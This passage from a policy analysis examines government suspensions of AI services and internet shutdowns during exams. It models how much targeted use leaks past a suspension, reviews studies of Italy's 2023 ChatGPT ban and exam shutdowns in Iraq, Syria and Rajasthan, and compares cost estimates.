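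Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a middle route. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could suit a suspension planned well in advance, but would take too long to set up for one needed the same day a danger appeared.

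### What to expect from each kind of provider

Every company discussed so far controls the service it is told to suspend. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering its own copy, but other companies may be running theirs. A government would have to send each of them an order. A large cloud company would probably comply, since it has offices, customers and contracts to protect. An anonymous host might have none of these, and a regulator may not know where to send the order. Officials could still ask network operators to block the host's site.

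The table estimates how much compliance to expect from each type of provider. None of the cases above involved an open-weight host, so the rows on those hosts are inferred from what a government could threaten.

| Provider | What the government can use | Compliance to expect | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed telecom operator | Licence, local equipment, connections through other companies | Very high, at the announced hour | Iraq's exam shutdowns |
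| Domestic AI company under close supervision | Power to suspend the service, need for official goodwill | Very high, perhaps without a formal order | Chinese companies during the gaokao |
| Domestic AI company facing a formal order | Legal penalties, public contracts | High and fast, with a possible court challenge | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Domestic AI company facing an informal request | Reputation, fear of a later order | Partial, and hard to verify for internal research | OpenAI and Anthropic on cryptography |
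| Foreign AI company with many local users | App stores, network blocks, fines where it has revenue | Moderate to high, usually after negotiation | DeepSeek in South Korea, Grok in Malaysia |
| Foreign AI company with few local users or assets | Network blocks | Low, unless other countries apply pressure too | None |
| Cloud company hosting an open-weight model | Local offices, contracts, fines | High for its own copy, with no effect on others | None |
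| Anonymous host of an open-weight model | Network blocks, if officials can find the site | Close to none | None |

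## How much use continues during a suspension

Some of the targeted use continues even when every provider that receives an order obeys it. Some people already use a service the order doesn't cover, some requests get past the filter, and some users find what they want elsewhere after a refusal. A simple model combines these three sources into an estimate of leakage.

Let *q* be the share of targeted use that goes to providers applying the suspension. Let *b* be the share of targeted requests that those providers refuse, and *s* the share of refused use that succeeds elsewhere, through evasion or substitution. Then:

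Use stopped = q × b × (1 − s)

Leakage = 1 − q × b × (1 − s)

In an invented example, users make 10,000 requests for help with a live exam question. Participating providers receive 9,000 of them (q = 0.90) and refuse 8,550 (b = 0.95). Of the refused requests, 2,565 then succeed elsewhere (s = 0.30), so the suspension stops 5,985 of the original 10,000, or about 60%, and leakage is about 40%.

### Why the average misleads

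An average is enough if the aim is to reduce the total amount of an activity, such as pupils using an AI model to do their homework. But governments usually order a suspension because of a small group with a strong reason to get around it. If 80% of that group's refused requests succeed elsewhere, the same suspension stops only about 17% of the group's use.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 requests come from these determined users and the rest from casual ones. The suspension stops about 56% of all requests, but 829 of the determined users' 1,000 requests still succeed. Determined users' share rises from 10% of all requests to 19% of successful ones.

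Even low leakage can be too much when one person who succeeds can send the answers to everyone else. If ten people independently try to get a stolen exam paper solved, and each has a 40% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Leakage matters less when each success helps only one cheat, because stopping half the attempts then prevents about half the harm.

The table shows what would help most against determined users. All the values are invented.

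| Case | q | b | s | Use stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Determined user | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Determined user, perfect filter | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Determined user, nearly every provider takes part | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 19% |
| Determined user, fewer alternatives | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 51% |

A better filter hardly matters if users can easily go elsewhere. Adding more providers to the suspension helps more than the fourth row suggests, because each one that joins also removes an alternative, which lowers *s*. The last provider outside the suspension can therefore matter far more than its market share suggests, especially if it is free and well known.

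Opportunity affects *s* as much as motivation does. During the gaokao, a candidate alone with a hidden phone would have a much lower *s* than a helper outside the hall, who has time to switch to a foreign service such as ChatGPT.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The best-studied suspension of an AI service is still Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. On 30 March, without public warning, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI cut off users with Italian internet addresses the next day (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

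The ban was a useful natural experiment because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used it to study about 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared how activity changed among users in Italy, Austria and France over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries equally would cancel out.

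The study's main measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a finished version of software for others to download. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish one. Over the next three working days in the data, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The study found no effect on users who listed no organisation.

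Interest in ways around the ban rose immediately. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points above the study's estimate of their level without the ban. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. These points measure relative search interest, not the share of Italians who searched. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by about 9%, but ordinary Tor use barely changed.

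Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost time finding a way around the ban and then returned to normal. That is plausible, but the evidence for the initial fall in output was thin. A programmer in the affected group published a release on only about 2.4% of days, and broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no significant fall.

The following year, the study was replaced by a larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which did not repeat the headline result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in output, although Italian users became less likely to close issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely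 to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find an overall loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy, measured by new projects and code contributions, was 6.4% lower during the ban. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, Bonabi and colleagues found that novices lost the most.

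Output was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth. Evasion alone doesn't explain this pattern, because if most programmers had found a way back to ChatGPT by the third week, they should still have had it in the fourth. The fourth-week fall was only weakly significant, however, so it may be due to chance.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that neither evasion nor substitution affected their results much, but their checks are weak. To test for evasion, they looked only at the first week, assuming few people would have a VPN by then. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data show that interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.

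Some programmers may have switched to Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant. Output fell by 5% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported, compared with 8.5% in projects using languages it did not fully support. This difference is consistent with switching, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether it occurred.

Bonabi and colleagues also say that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available in the three countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, but Bard did not launch in the European Union until July 2023, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right about the main rivals. Smaller services may still have filled some of the gap. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) lists the ChatGPT-related searches that rose fastest in those weeks, which include the names of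 lesser-known chatbots as well as many searches for VPNs.

The same study analysed 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on the social network X and found mostly negative views of the ban, along with users helping each other get around it. The title calls such bans ineffective, which goes further than the evidence. The researchers selected posts that contained at least one of ten keywords, including "VPN" and "alternative", so the sample was bound to include many people discussing evasion. People who simply waited for ChatGPT to return had little reason to post.

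The table compares the four studies of people's work.

| Study | Comparison | Part of the ban covered | Main finding for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | About 8,000 programmers in three countries | First five working days in the data | Releases down about 50% for two days, in one group |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 programmers in four countries | First four working days | No significant overall change in output |
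| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in three countries | All four weeks | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2025 | Financial analysts in Italy and abroad | Whole ban | Less AI use and fewer forecasts |

None of these studies estimates how much use continued, and the change in output is a poor proxy for it. A small fall in output could mean that most programmers kept using ChatGPT, or that they stopped and managed well without it.

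The study that comes closest to measuring use itself is *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which looked for signs of AI-generated text in financial analysts' work. AI use by analysts in Italy fell during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the drop in forecasts was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Evasion was therefore far from complete, at least in this profession.

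Analysts may have found evasion harder than programmers did. Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) point out that many employers restrict what staff can do on company networks, whereas many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms. Such restrictions would also explain why the first GitHub study found an effect only on people who listed an organisation. Employees may comply at work with a ban they would ignore at home because they want to keep their jobs.

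The ban is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT was then four months old, had few serious rivals and was not yet part of many people's work. Users who lose one AI service today have many more alternatives, so much more use would probably continue on other services if a single provider were banned.

### Countries where ChatGPT was never available

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and some of those countries' governments also restrict it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions reduced its use in science. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts, trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran that software on preprints (papers that researchers post online before publication).

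One study estimated that by August 2023 authors had used ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where it was legally available. The gap had opened before the first major Chinese chatbot was released to the public. However, the study found no significant difference between countries with and without access during the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

The blocks almost certainly didn't cause the higher use. Chinese scientists have more reason than British ones to want help with written English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still slightly higher in the blocked ones. But demand may also differ between China and South Korea. Leakage depends on how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without a block, which nobody observed.

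The measure is also indirect, because the software looks for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". It flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, and it misses anyone who used ChatGPT only for code or analysis. Even so, the estimated use in China is far too high to be mostly error. Millions of potential customers had a lasting reason to want access, and a market of intermediaries soon formed to sell it to them.

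### Whether exam shutdowns reduce cheating

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation that uses exam results to test whether internet shutdowns reduce cheating. The public evidence is mostly officials' assurances, critics' objections and individual scandals. It ought to be better, since governments have repeated exam shutdowns for about a decade and every exam produces results.

Shutdowns are meant to solve a real problem. Exam questions used to appear on social media in Syria before the government began its blackouts, according to The Record's *It's exam time in Syria*. Access Now reports that Algeria first blocked social media during exams in 2016, after questions leaked online. Neither case shows how much the restrictions helped.

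An exam for would-be teachers in the Indian state of Rajasthan shows why officials' assurances on the day of a shutdown are weak evidence. In September 2021 the authorities shut down the internet across several districts, including Jaipur, where the shutdown ran from 8:00 to 17:00. WHDH's *Internet goes dark for millions* quotes an official there, Dinesh Kumar Yadav, as saying that "because of the internet shutdown" the paper had not leaked.

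Less than five months later, the state's chief minister, Ashok Gehlot, cancelled one of the exam's two levels amid accusations of large-scale irregularities. Careers360's *REET 2021* (2022) reported that Gehlot also promised a law with strict measures against leaks. The shutdown may have slowed the spread of a stolen paper, but it did not prevent the cancellation.

Syria, by contrast, held its 2026 exams without a shutdown or a reported leak. In 2025, according to the Internet Society, the government said it had studied alternatives to cutting mobile service but could not introduce any in time. In 2026 it left the network on, and the communications ministry gave the education ministry other technology to combat cheating, the Syrian Future Movement said. About 830,000 candidates sat the exams. The director of exams said afterwards that no questions had leaked, and the education minister, Mohammad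 Abdulrahman Turko, said the ministry had recorded no breach or leak.

These claims come from the people responsible for the exams, who would be embarrassed by a leak, as Yadav would have been in Jaipur. They also cover only leaked questions, not help that candidates got during the exam. Still, they weaken the case that Syria needs a shutdown to hold a credible exam. A large leak would have been hard to hide, because leaked questions spread on the network that the government had left running.

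Iraq's 2026 debate produced little new evidence. In Shafaq News's account, neither the education ministry nor its critics gave figures on cheating. The ministry could compare the number of leaks before and after it shortened the cuts. If leaks did not increase, the earlier cuts were longer than necessary.

Opponents of shutdowns tend to overstate their case too. Kreitem calls them ineffective, and Ahmed Al-Shaarawy, who teaches digital media at the University of Damascus, told SMEX that they had failed to prevent cheating. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns during Exams* says more carefully that there is "no evidence" that they prevent it. That is a good reason not to impose a large burden on the public, but nobody has shown that shutdowns have no effect. Cloudflare's *Exam time means Internet disruptions in Syria, Sudan and Algeria* calls their effectiveness unclear, which is about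 right.

In *Why school exams are disrupting everyone's internet access* (2022), the Internet Society made the most believable criticism of shutdowns, which is that they often fail to deter the most determined cheats because exam results can decide a student's future. In the model, a shutdown has a very high *q* and *b*, since it cuts off nearly every online service at once. Its leakage comes mainly from *s*, through hidden earpieces, corrupt staff and papers that circulate before the shutdown begins.

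Researchers could learn much more from how these shutdowns already vary across years and regions. Jordan skipped its restrictions for one year, Syria went from cutting its whole network to cutting nothing within two years, and the Kurdistan Region keeps a different schedule from the rest of Iraq.

Researchers could test the restrictions' effect by looking for groups of candidates in the same hall or town who gave identical *wrong* answers, which are hard to explain except by copying or a shared source. If such groups became more common in years without restrictions, while security in the halls stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the restrictions worked. Comparing average marks from different years would not be enough, because exams vary in difficulty. Education ministries hold the answer sheets and could share them without candidates' names.

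### Open-weight models

An order to providers can't stop people from running open-weight models on their own machines. A small model can run on a phone with no internet connection, so signal jamming or a complete network shutdown wouldn't stop it either, and the only remaining barrier would be the ban on phones in the exam hall.

In the model, people who already use such copies are not counted in *q*, and people who switch to them after a refusal add to *s*. Both groups would remain even if every company in the world took part.

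The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a suspension can still block tasks that only the newest models can do. But good open-weight models can already solve most school exam questions, and a helper with a suitable computer could use one throughout the gaokao.

The gap between leading and open-weight models makes a suspension more effective for tasks at the edge of what AI can do, such as finding new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but only until open-weight models catch up. If the gap were six months, a capability that first appeared in a leading model in January would reach open-weight models in about July. A suspension in March could work well, but anyone with the right hardware could get around one in September by running an open-weight model.

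Hardware requirements extend the protection a little. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, which a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent but most individuals can't. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are less capable, so a teenager with a laptop loses more capability during a suspension than a company does.

The gap is also narrower for tasks where the user can check the answer. If a leading model succeeds at some task on 80% of attempts and an open-weight model on only 30%, five independent attempts give the weaker model an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone testing software for a flaw can see which attempt worked, so the weaker model may be nearly as useful to them, but an exam candidate can't tell which of five different answers to a physics question is right.

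Suspending the leading models is therefore most effective at stopping tasks that are new, need expensive hardware and have answers that are hard to check. Before ordering a suspension, officials would need to test the best open-weight models on the particular task, since a general ranking may not reflect how well they perform it. Anthropic made a similar point about the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws.

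### Notice, length and repetition

Advance notice makes evasion easier. Italians had no warning in 2023, so they began looking for alternatives only after they had lost access. People who know the date can find another service or download an open-weight model beforehand, so *s* is high from the first minute. Exam dates are public, so anyone planning to cheat can prepare in this way even if the government never announces a suspension.

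Advance notice also lets people do the work early. A candidate can't ask about an exam question that nobody outside the exam authority has seen, but someone preparing a cyberattack can finish the AI-assisted part the day before. Others can wait until the suspension ends. The formula counts a postponed request as stopped, which is reasonable for an exam, where an answer is worthless an hour late, but would greatly exaggerate the effect on an attacker with no deadline.

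A longer suspension gives people more time to find alternatives. In Italy, the extra searches for VPNs faded over the three days after the first working day, which is consistent with users having found a solution. As an invented example, if *s* were 0.10 in the first hour, 0.30 after a day and 0.60 after a week, the suspension in the first example would stop 77% of targeted use at the start, 60% after a day and 34% after a week. A suspension of a few hours can end before most casual users look for an alternative, but a determined user can still switch to one prepared in advance.

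No study appears to have measured how leakage changes when governments or companies repeat an AI suspension. Some of the preparations users make for one suspension will last until the next, so the second should start with a higher *s* than the first. For example, many of the people who downloaded VPN apps when India blocked Telegram will still have them at the next block.

Repetition can also help the organisers. In China, homework services joined the AI companies' restrictions in 2026, which raised *q* and removed an obvious substitute. Companies can also study the previous year's failures and improve their filters, although a year is long enough for new products to appear whose makers nobody has asked to take part. Comparing visits to chatbots outside the scheme during each gaokao with visits in the same hours a week earlier would help show whether users or organisers are learning faster.

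## What a suspension costs people who are not its target

The best evidence on what bystanders lose comes from the 2021 exam shutdown in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2025) estimates that the shutdown reduced economic activity by 25–35% for a day.

### A day without mobile internet in Rajasthan

On Sunday 26 September 2021, several districts suspended mobile internet from 6:00 to 18:00, and others did the same without announcing it. About 25 million people lost access. Few had another connection, since wired lines made up less than 4% of India's internet subscriptions. In Jaipur, the state capital, 80,000 shops reportedly closed.

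Very little data exists on hourly purchases in Rajasthan, because credit cards are rare in India and the main mobile payment systems did not sell their records. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke used phone locations instead. Veraset, a data company, supplied 126 million location records from 3.8 million phones in and around the state, covering the same 12 hours on four Sundays. A phone can find its position by satellite without an internet connection, and many apps store positions and send them later. Even so, the areas that lost service produced only about a quarter of their usual records.

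The researchers measured economic activity as the share of these records that came from within 150 metres of a business, compared with the average for the three previous Sundays. They had mapped about 108,000 shops and other commercial and industrial sites. A plain count would have fallen simply because phones were offline, but a share avoids this problem, provided that apps stored positions equally well near shops and elsewhere.

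Nobody had a reliable map of where the internet was off, so the method had to draw one. It looks for a surface that fits the readings and is smooth nearly everywhere, but can drop sharply along a boundary. It chooses the surface with the lowest score:

Score = λ × misfit + roughness + ν × boundary length

Misfit is the distance between the surface and the readings, and roughness is how much the surface varies in areas away from any boundary. The weights λ and ν balance the three terms. Adding a boundary lowers the score only if the readings on its two sides differ enough to justify its length. The drop across the boundary is the estimated effect.

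When applied to all the phone records, the method closely traced the state border and also found an area in the north-west where the internet had stayed on. The records near businesses produced a similar boundary. Inside that boundary, activity was about 35% lower in the east and 60% lower in the west, where data was sparse. Outside it, activity was up to 5% above its recent average.

The 35% figure is a finding about visits to commercial areas. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke multiplied it by 0.7, the lowest correlation between movement and GDP in the earlier studies they used, to get the 25% figure for output. This makes the 25% a rough guess, not the bottom of a margin of error, because a correlation measures only how closely two things move together. It doesn't measure how far one falls when the other falls by a given amount.

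A phone near a shop may belong to a customer, an employee or someone walking past, and its location doesn't show whether anyone spent money. The exam may also have changed where people went, since hundreds of thousands of candidates sat it that day. Comparing places across the state border can't separate the two effects, because the shutdown and the exam were both on the same side. The connected area in the north-west helps a little, because it was inside Rajasthan and activity held up better there, but that part of the state has the least data.

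Some spending may only have moved to another day. The study found no recovery on the Monday, but people could have shopped later in the week, or on the Saturday, since several districts had announced the shutdown in advance.

The estimate also covers only the drop at the state boundary, so a town far inside Rajasthan could have lost more or less. It would not include the losses of a supplier in Delhi who couldn't reach customers in Jaipur. People did not seem to leave the state to get online, since 2.66% of phones near the border crossed it during the shutdown, compared with the usual 3.57%. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke suggest that losing live navigation may have discouraged some trips.

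A large fall is believable for a 12-hour daytime shutdown in a place where people pay by phone even for small purchases. Applying the same percentage to a brief shutdown at dawn would be a mistake.

### Formulas and online calculators

Most published cost figures come from a formula instead of a measurement. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated the cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. For a national internet shutdown, the formula amounts to:

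Cost = annual GDP × share of the year offline × digital share of GDP × 2.54

For developing countries, West used an average digital share of 4.9%. The 2.54 multiplier combines the direct loss with knock-on losses elsewhere in the economy, which are assumed to be 1.54 times the direct loss. This multiplier is the weakest part of the formula because it comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supported 1.54 other jobs. That is weak evidence of what a builder or a restaurant loses when the internet goes off for an hour.

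West called the results conservative because they leave out lost tax revenue, worker productivity and business confidence. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argues that this kind of formula may overestimate losses because it may not account for other causes of changes in output. Both criticisms can be right, since the formula leaves out some real losses but also counts a purchase delayed by an hour as lost.

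NetBlocks (2018) put this approach online in its Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), launched with help from the Internet Society. COST combines a modified version of West's formula with a method developed for African countries. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, published by the VPN review site Top10VPN, used COST to estimate that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million that year. That was less than 1% of the report's $19.7 billion total for all shutdowns, mainly because exam shutdowns are so short.

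The Internet Society later built its own calculator, NetLoss, which relies on statistics instead of an assumed digital share. The model first uses a country's conflicts, elections and previous shutdowns to predict how many days of shutdown it will have. It then estimates how GDP changes with the predicted number of days, allowing for factors such as inflation and urbanisation (Internet Society, 2025). This works only if elections and past shutdowns don't affect the economy in other ways, which is doubtful. For example, companies often delay investment before an election.

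NetLoss can produce surprisingly small estimates. In the Internet Society's own example, a total shutdown of India for ten days costs about $83 million, or only 0.03% of the country's output over those days. This is partly because the calculator multiplies the loss by the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type (35% in the example). The same blackout would therefore get a lower estimate in a year when the government also blocked more apps, even though its victims would be no better off.

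Tagat and colleagues, whose research underlies NetLoss, estimated that each additional day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person on average across 92 countries. That figure is far too high for a country like Iraq, whose entire output is only about $15 per person per day. Differences in how the two figures treat prices explain only part of the gap. The estimate probably also includes damage from the wars and unrest that often accompany long shutdowns.

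### The cost of 90 minutes in Iraq

Iraq's GDP was $259.8 billion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Iraq*, an economic outlook from April 2026. A year has 8,760 hours, so West's formula gives the following cost for one shutdown from 6:00 to 7:30:

$259.8 billion × (1.5 ÷ 8,760) × 0.049 × 2.54 ≈ $5.5 million

Iraq's economy produces about $44 million in an average 90 minutes. Under the formula, $2.2 million of that is digital output, and knock-on losses add $3.4 million. The total of $5.6 million is about 12 cents per Iraqi, or roughly $6 for each of the 900,000 middle school exam candidates. At the same rate, one of the 50-minute cuts that Iraq introduced in August 2026 would cost about $3.1 million.

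Other methods produce very different estimates for the same 90 minutes. NetBlocks' *Iraq shuts down internet to prevent cheating in national science exams* (2019) estimated a loss of up to $10 million per exam session, for cuts of about two hours. According to Kreitem, NetLoss puts the cost of a 24-hour shutdown in Iraq at around $4.2 million and 45 jobs. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives a rule of thumb of 1% of daily GDP for countries with medium connectivity and 0.4% for countries with low connectivity. The table scales each estimate to 90 minutes.

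| Method | Estimated cost of a 90-minute cut |
|---|---|
| NetBlocks, 2019 estimate | Up to $7.5 million |
| West's formula | $5.5 million |
| West's formula, non-oil economy only | $2.6 million |
| West's formula without the multiplier | $2.2 million |
| Global Network Initiative, medium connectivity | $440,000 |
| NetLoss | $260,000 |
| Global Network Initiative, low connectivity | $180,000 |

The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, so none of them deserves much confidence. The non-oil row is more realistic than West's original version, because oil makes up about 53% of Iraq's GDP and oilfields keep producing during a shutdown. The national shutdown also doesn't cover the Kurdistan Region, and excluding it would lower the figure further. On the other hand, 4.9% was a projection for 2016, and Iraqis now buy far more online.

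All these methods assign the same loss to a cut at dawn as to one of equal length at noon. If digital business between 6:00 and 7:30 runs at a quarter of its average level, West's $5.5 million falls to $1.4 million. If three-quarters of that business takes place later the same morning, the lasting loss is about $350,000. But if midday business runs at twice the average, a 90-minute cut then would cost $11 million before any of it was recovered. These proportions are invented, but hourly records from Iraqi payment and delivery companies could provide real ones.

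Running the shutdown early in the day therefore probably limits the harm more than shortening it from 90 minutes to 50. A shutdown meant to stop outside help can't run that early, because it has to happen during the exam, when most businesses are open.

### Losses that GDP leaves out

Some people need the internet most at dawn because they work with people in time zones further east. A cut from 6:00 to 7:30 in Baghdad covers 11:00 to 12:30 in China and 8:30 to 10:00 in India. An Iraqi importer who deals with a factory in Guangzhou loses the end of the Chinese working morning. Someone in Baghdad who works remotely for an Indian company could miss the first meetings of the day.

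An Algerian travel agency reported in the Internet Society's *The Real Impact of Internet Shutdowns* that it couldn't contact customers abroad and missed deadlines for ticket reservations during the country's disruptions. The agency estimated its own losses at 10% per day. Even a short interruption can do lasting damage, because once an airline releases an unpaid seat, the agency may not be able to get it back an hour later.

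Medical contact matters far more than its contribution to GDP suggests. Access Now warns that patients struggle to get care during exam shutdowns. West describes a mobile shutdown for a military parade in Pakistan in March 2015 that affected a major hospital near Islamabad. In an exam shutdown that leaves ordinary calls working, a patient can still phone for an ambulance, but a nurse can't send a doctor a photograph of a wound. Even if the resulting delay caused serious harm, a formula based on GDP would put its cost near zero.

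Electronic payments make a shutdown more disruptive, and cash is only a partial substitute. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke note that many Indian cash machines have run out of cash during shutdowns. Ammar Daoud Al-Ithawi, a communications specialist at Al-Nahrain University, raised a similar concern about Iraq with SMEX, but it was about payments interrupted during official working hours. A shutdown that ends at 7:30 avoids most of those interruptions.

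Iraq's exam shutdowns overlap with the morning commute. Ride-hailing and delivery apps in the country handle millions of transactions each month, according to Chatham House's *Why Iraq must embrace a digital‑economy strategy*. A driver who normally works from six loses 90 minutes of fares. Some passengers will travel later, but others will walk or take a bus, and the driver can't recover those fares.

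Costs also rise sharply once a shutdown lasts for days. Shafaq News cites an estimate by rights organisations that Iraq's near-total shutdown during the protests of October 2019 cost almost $951 million in one week. The shutdown disrupted thousands of businesses, including transport and tourism companies. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of exam shutdowns, which are shorter, because few businesses can postpone a week's work.

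### What AI outages show

When an AI service fails without warning, researchers can see what people do without it. Such an outage resembles a suspension of the whole service, except that nobody can prepare for it.

Cheng Qiang, Zhao Yue and a colleague studied US share trading during ChatGPT outages, according to Singapore Management University. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours and averaging roughly two hours. Trading volume fell significantly during these outages. They came at different times of day, so a regular market pattern is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same time. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret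 that news.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, compared small investors' trading in five-minute intervals with and without an outage, adjusting for each company's size, recent returns and volatility. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

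In *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, LeCompte (2026) describes a newer study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because one service can fail while the others keep running, researchers could compare an outage at one company with one that affects several. The difference would show how much people rely on substitutes, which a government would need to know before suspending a capability at every provider.

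These studies are good evidence that people use AI in their work and that some of them do less work when the service fails. They don't show how much anyone loses. An investor who doesn't trade during a two-hour outage may trade that afternoon, or may have avoided a bad decision. One trader's gain is often another's loss, so less trading can leave the public no worse off.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gives a better idea of who loses most. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 15.2% among programmers who were new to GitHub but did not change significantly among more experienced users. They also say that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but productivity in that period did not differ significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence for lasting harm is weak. The larger loss among novices is also uncertain, because Kreitmeir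 and Raschky's second study suggested the opposite.

The stock market reacted more strongly than the programmers did. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI performed about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. Investors probably feared that the ban would last or that stricter regulation would follow, since few companies would lose 9% of their value from going without a chatbot for a month. A suspension with a believable end date should cause much less of this damage.

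None of the studies examines a planned suspension of one function. China's restrictions during the gaokao, which also stopped university students from using photo tools for their own work, could provide a better test. A company could count how many of the users it refused came back that evening, switched to typing or gave up.

### Why an AI company's revenue is a poor measure

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how much business now depends on these services. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. That averages about $7.7 million an hour. By comparison, West's formula puts the cost of disconnecting most of Iraq for 90 minutes at $5.5 million.

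But users could lose more or less than $7.7 million if Claude went offline for an hour. Customers generally pay for a service because it is worth more to them than it costs, so they could lose more than they paid for that hour. A subscriber who pays $20 a month might miss a deadline and lose a contract worth thousands of dollars. Another might be asleep and lose nothing. Many others could do the work later or use a rival model, and lose only a little time.

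An hour-long suspension would not necessarily cost Anthropic much either. Monthly subscribers have already paid, so the company keeps their money unless it offers refunds or they cancel. Businesses that pay per request would pay nothing during that hour, but some would send the same requests afterwards. The company would also save a little on electricity, although it would still have to pay for most of its computing capacity. A long or badly handled outage could cost more than the hour's revenue if customers moved to a competitor.

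Suspending a single function would cost far less. If, hypothetically, half of the company's revenue came from customers who pay by use, and 3% of that came from the suspended function, a three-hour suspension would put about $350,000 of revenue at risk, compared with the $23 million the company earns on average in three hours. The real figure would depend on the function, since coding tools probably earn an AI company much more than a tool that solves photographed homework. If the function supports long-running AI agents, an interruption could also waste work they had already done.

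### Who pays at each level

West's formulas suggest that blocking apps costs far less per hour than cutting the whole network. They use 0.23% of GDP for free services such as Google, Facebook and WhatsApp, and 4.9% for the whole digital economy. At these rates, a 90-minute national shutdown costs about as much as a 32-hour national block on those free services.

A narrow restriction can cost more than a broad one if it lasts long enough. In West's data, 14 national app blocks cost $1.04 billion over a combined 273 days, while 36 national internet shutdowns cost $295 million over about 20 days. The comparison is rough because the countries differ, but it helps explain why India's six-day block on Telegram, which has about 150 million users there, could do more economic damage than a much broader cut lasting an hour.

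The formula is less useful for estimating the cost of suspending one function. In January 2016 Morocco blocked internet calls on services such as WhatsApp and Skype, and West put the cost at $320 million over 182 days. The calculation used the full value of free apps, though the block targeted only calls. It also left out the extra money telecom operators could earn when people paid for ordinary calls instead.

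| What the government suspends | Who bears most of the cost | What they can still use | Who may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | Nearly everyone in the area, especially businesses that take orders or payments online | Cash, ordinary calls where they still work, satellite internet for a few | Almost nobody |
| One app | Its users, and businesses that find customers through it | Rival apps, or the same app through a VPN | Rival apps and VPN companies |
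| One function of an AI service | People who use that function for legitimate work | The rest of the service, other providers, doing the task themselves | Providers outside the suspension |
| A whole AI model | All its customers, including companies that built products on it | Another model, if they can switch in time | Rival AI companies |

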